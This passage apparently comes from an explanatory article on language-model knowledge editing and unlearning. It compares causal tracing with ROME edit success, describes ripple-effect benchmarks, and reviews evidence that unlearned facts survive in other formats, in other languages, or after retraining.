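Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact by tracing barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and rewrite scores was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

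Those percentages overstate how precisely the mismatch was measured. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain, and much of it probably came from the failures at layer 28. But the mismatch also appeared with other editing methods and other measures of success, such as paraphrases and neighbours. Across all the methods and goals tested, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

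One of those goals was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Even for erasure, knowing where causal tracing located the fact gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Tracing results were more clearly related to editing success, though still weakly, when the edit had to restore the right answer for a disturbed subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing itself.

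The two papers' results are compatible, because middle layers can be a good place to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't identify the best layer for editing it. Tracing located many facts in GPT-J at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 almost always worked.

### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions: which activations carry information about the answer during one run, and which weights can be edited to change that answer. Similarly, a traffic camera can show that most cars reach a city by one bridge, but the best place to redirect them may be a road sign miles earlier.

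They also suggest how this could happen inside a transformer. An edited layer could add enough evidence for "Glasgow" to the residual stream to outweigh the evidence for "Ankara" from five or ten other layers. ROME's search for $v_*$ makes this easy because it requires only that the whole network predict "Glasgow", so if other layers still supply "Ankara", the search can find a value strong enough to outweigh them. If so, many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues find the idea surprising because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage.

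Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their finding that the subject's vector must pass through several layers before a model can recall a fact. An edit may work because it changes one of these necessary steps, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. For example, one layer might help identify Gazi University so that a later layer can supply its city. Changing the earlier layer's output could then make the model answer "Glasgow" without changing the weights that supply "Ankara".

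They did not test this by editing. ROME still scores high when it edits layers as late as 25 in GPT-J. This fits the outweighing explanation better, because processing of the subject was usually complete by about layer 5 or 8 in the models Hochman and colleagues studied. Those were different models, however, and both explanations could be partly right. A direct test would edit the same fact at layers on and off its computation path. If necessary steps matter, edits on the path should work better or need smaller weight changes.

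### Facts that should change with the edit

If Gazi University moves to Glasgow, its country should change from Turkey to the United Kingdom. CounterFact's three pass rates don't check this. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences *ripple effects*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

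| Test | What the researchers check | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's siblings | Yes, to include Prince |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | Yes |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | Yes |
| Another name | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Yes |
| Other correct answers | Whether Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
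| Other relations | Prince's mother | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the intended fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, while edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best. The models could therefore work out some of the consequences that the edits failed to produce, although a fact in the prompt is also easier to use in a question with several steps.

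An edit can fail a ripple test even if it changed the place where the fact was stored. A database with separate entries for a university's city and country would also become inconsistent if someone changed only the city. A model may likewise store "Gazi University is in Turkey" separately from the university's city, and it may store a fact separately from its reverse. Meng and colleagues note that ROME needs two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

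### Removal that depends on the format

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model instead of replacing it, for example because it is private or dangerous. Methods for this are called *unlearning*. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested several on facts about 200 famous people. Rejection tuning trains a model to answer questions about these people with replies such as "I don't know". Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on text about them, which makes that text less probable. Their own method, concept redirection, makes a rank-one change to an MLP layer, much like ROME, so that the model treats, for example, Stephen King as Donald Trump.

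The table shows the average probability of the right answer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the fourth column, the model had to spell out its answer character by character. The last column covers people the model was meant to remember.

| | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Open question, other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% | 58.9% |
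| Rejection tuning | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% | 30.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 53.9% |
| Concept redirection | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% | 56.8% |

Rejection tuning seems largely to have taught the model to refuse open questions. It lowered the probability by 58% on open questions but by only 6% in multiple choice, or about 9% when measured against the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered the probability by 48% for people the model was meant to remember. Someone who tested it only with open questions might therefore conclude that the model had forgotten much of what it knew.

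Concept redirection did better in every format and hardly affected the model's answers about other people. But it left multiple-choice accuracy well above chance, and its design gives no reason to think it erases anything. If King's name leads the model to facts about Trump, the facts about King could remain in the weights with nothing leading the model to them.

Other tests have found similar gaps. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that unlearning looks much more effective when it trains on the test's own question-and-answer pairs than when it trains on sentences. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found, across 174 combinations of language and script, that removing a fact in one often leaves it accessible in others. For instance, unlearning with Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet had little effect on the same questions in Hindi's own script. Elhelo and colleagues,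 who found partly separate neurons for different formats, warn that editing or removing a fact in one format may leave it intact in others.

### Retraining as a test of erasure

Testing more formats and languages helps, but nobody can try every question. Evaluators therefore train the altered model a little further on data that doesn't contain the answers, then test it again. This training can stop the model from refusing or make a stored fact accessible again, but it can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the data. If the answers return, the alteration probably suppressed the facts without removing them from the weights.

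The test needs a control, because a model may infer or guess some of the answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal control as a model that was never trained on the facts, which should not gain them from unrelated data. Suppose an unlearned model answers 5% of the questions before this extra training and 40% afterwards, while the control goes from 5% to 8%. The extra training can account for about 3 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 32 suggest that information remained in its weights.

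Several studies have found such recoveries. In *BLUR* (2025), additional training partly reversed every unlearning method tested, even though the training text did not contain the information needed to answer the test questions. The effect was stronger when the text overlapped more with the removed material. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on a small share of the removed facts, and accuracy on the other removed facts rose substantially. This is better evidence of suppression than higher accuracy on the retrained facts would be, since the model could have learned those again.

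Removed facts do not always return after retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, then retrained it on two of them. The model then correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics, and 9 of 60 after longer retraining. This is far from full recovery, but without a control it is unclear how many of the nine correct answers came from the original weights.

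A model can also pass a retraining test for the wrong reason. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had gone through different unlearning methods. With two of the methods, accuracy on the material they were meant to remove rose by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their behaviour in general, so their low recovery doesn't show that they had lost that material in particular.

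*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that how readily answers return depends on the format of the new training data and on how much the evaluator knows about the removal method, so a failure to recover a fact may reflect a poor attempt. It also found that TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains accidental patterns linking the facts to be removed with those to be kept. Retraining on the kept facts can therefore help a model guess the removed ones. The test can err in both directions, but a large recovery beyond that of a good control is much stronger evidence that a fact remained than no recovery is that it was gone.

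### What a passed test supports

If the edit to Gazi University passes all three CounterFact tests, it shows that the new weights in that layer are enough to make the model prefer Glasgow in the tested wordings, with little effect on the tested neighbours. Showing that the layer used to store "Ankara" would require evidence from the unedited model, and a causal trace alone would not be enough. Showing that the model now treats the university as being in Glasgow would require ripple tests in addition to the CounterFact tests.

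Passing a removal test supports a claim about access, such as that the model no longer gives the answer to open questions in English. The claim can be broader if the model also fails to give the answer in other formats and languages and after retraining, but otherwise still works normally. Even then, "we could not recover it" is more accurate than "it is gone". The main exception is a model trained from the start on text without the fact, because its developers know that it was never trained on the fact, although it may still be able to infer it from other facts.
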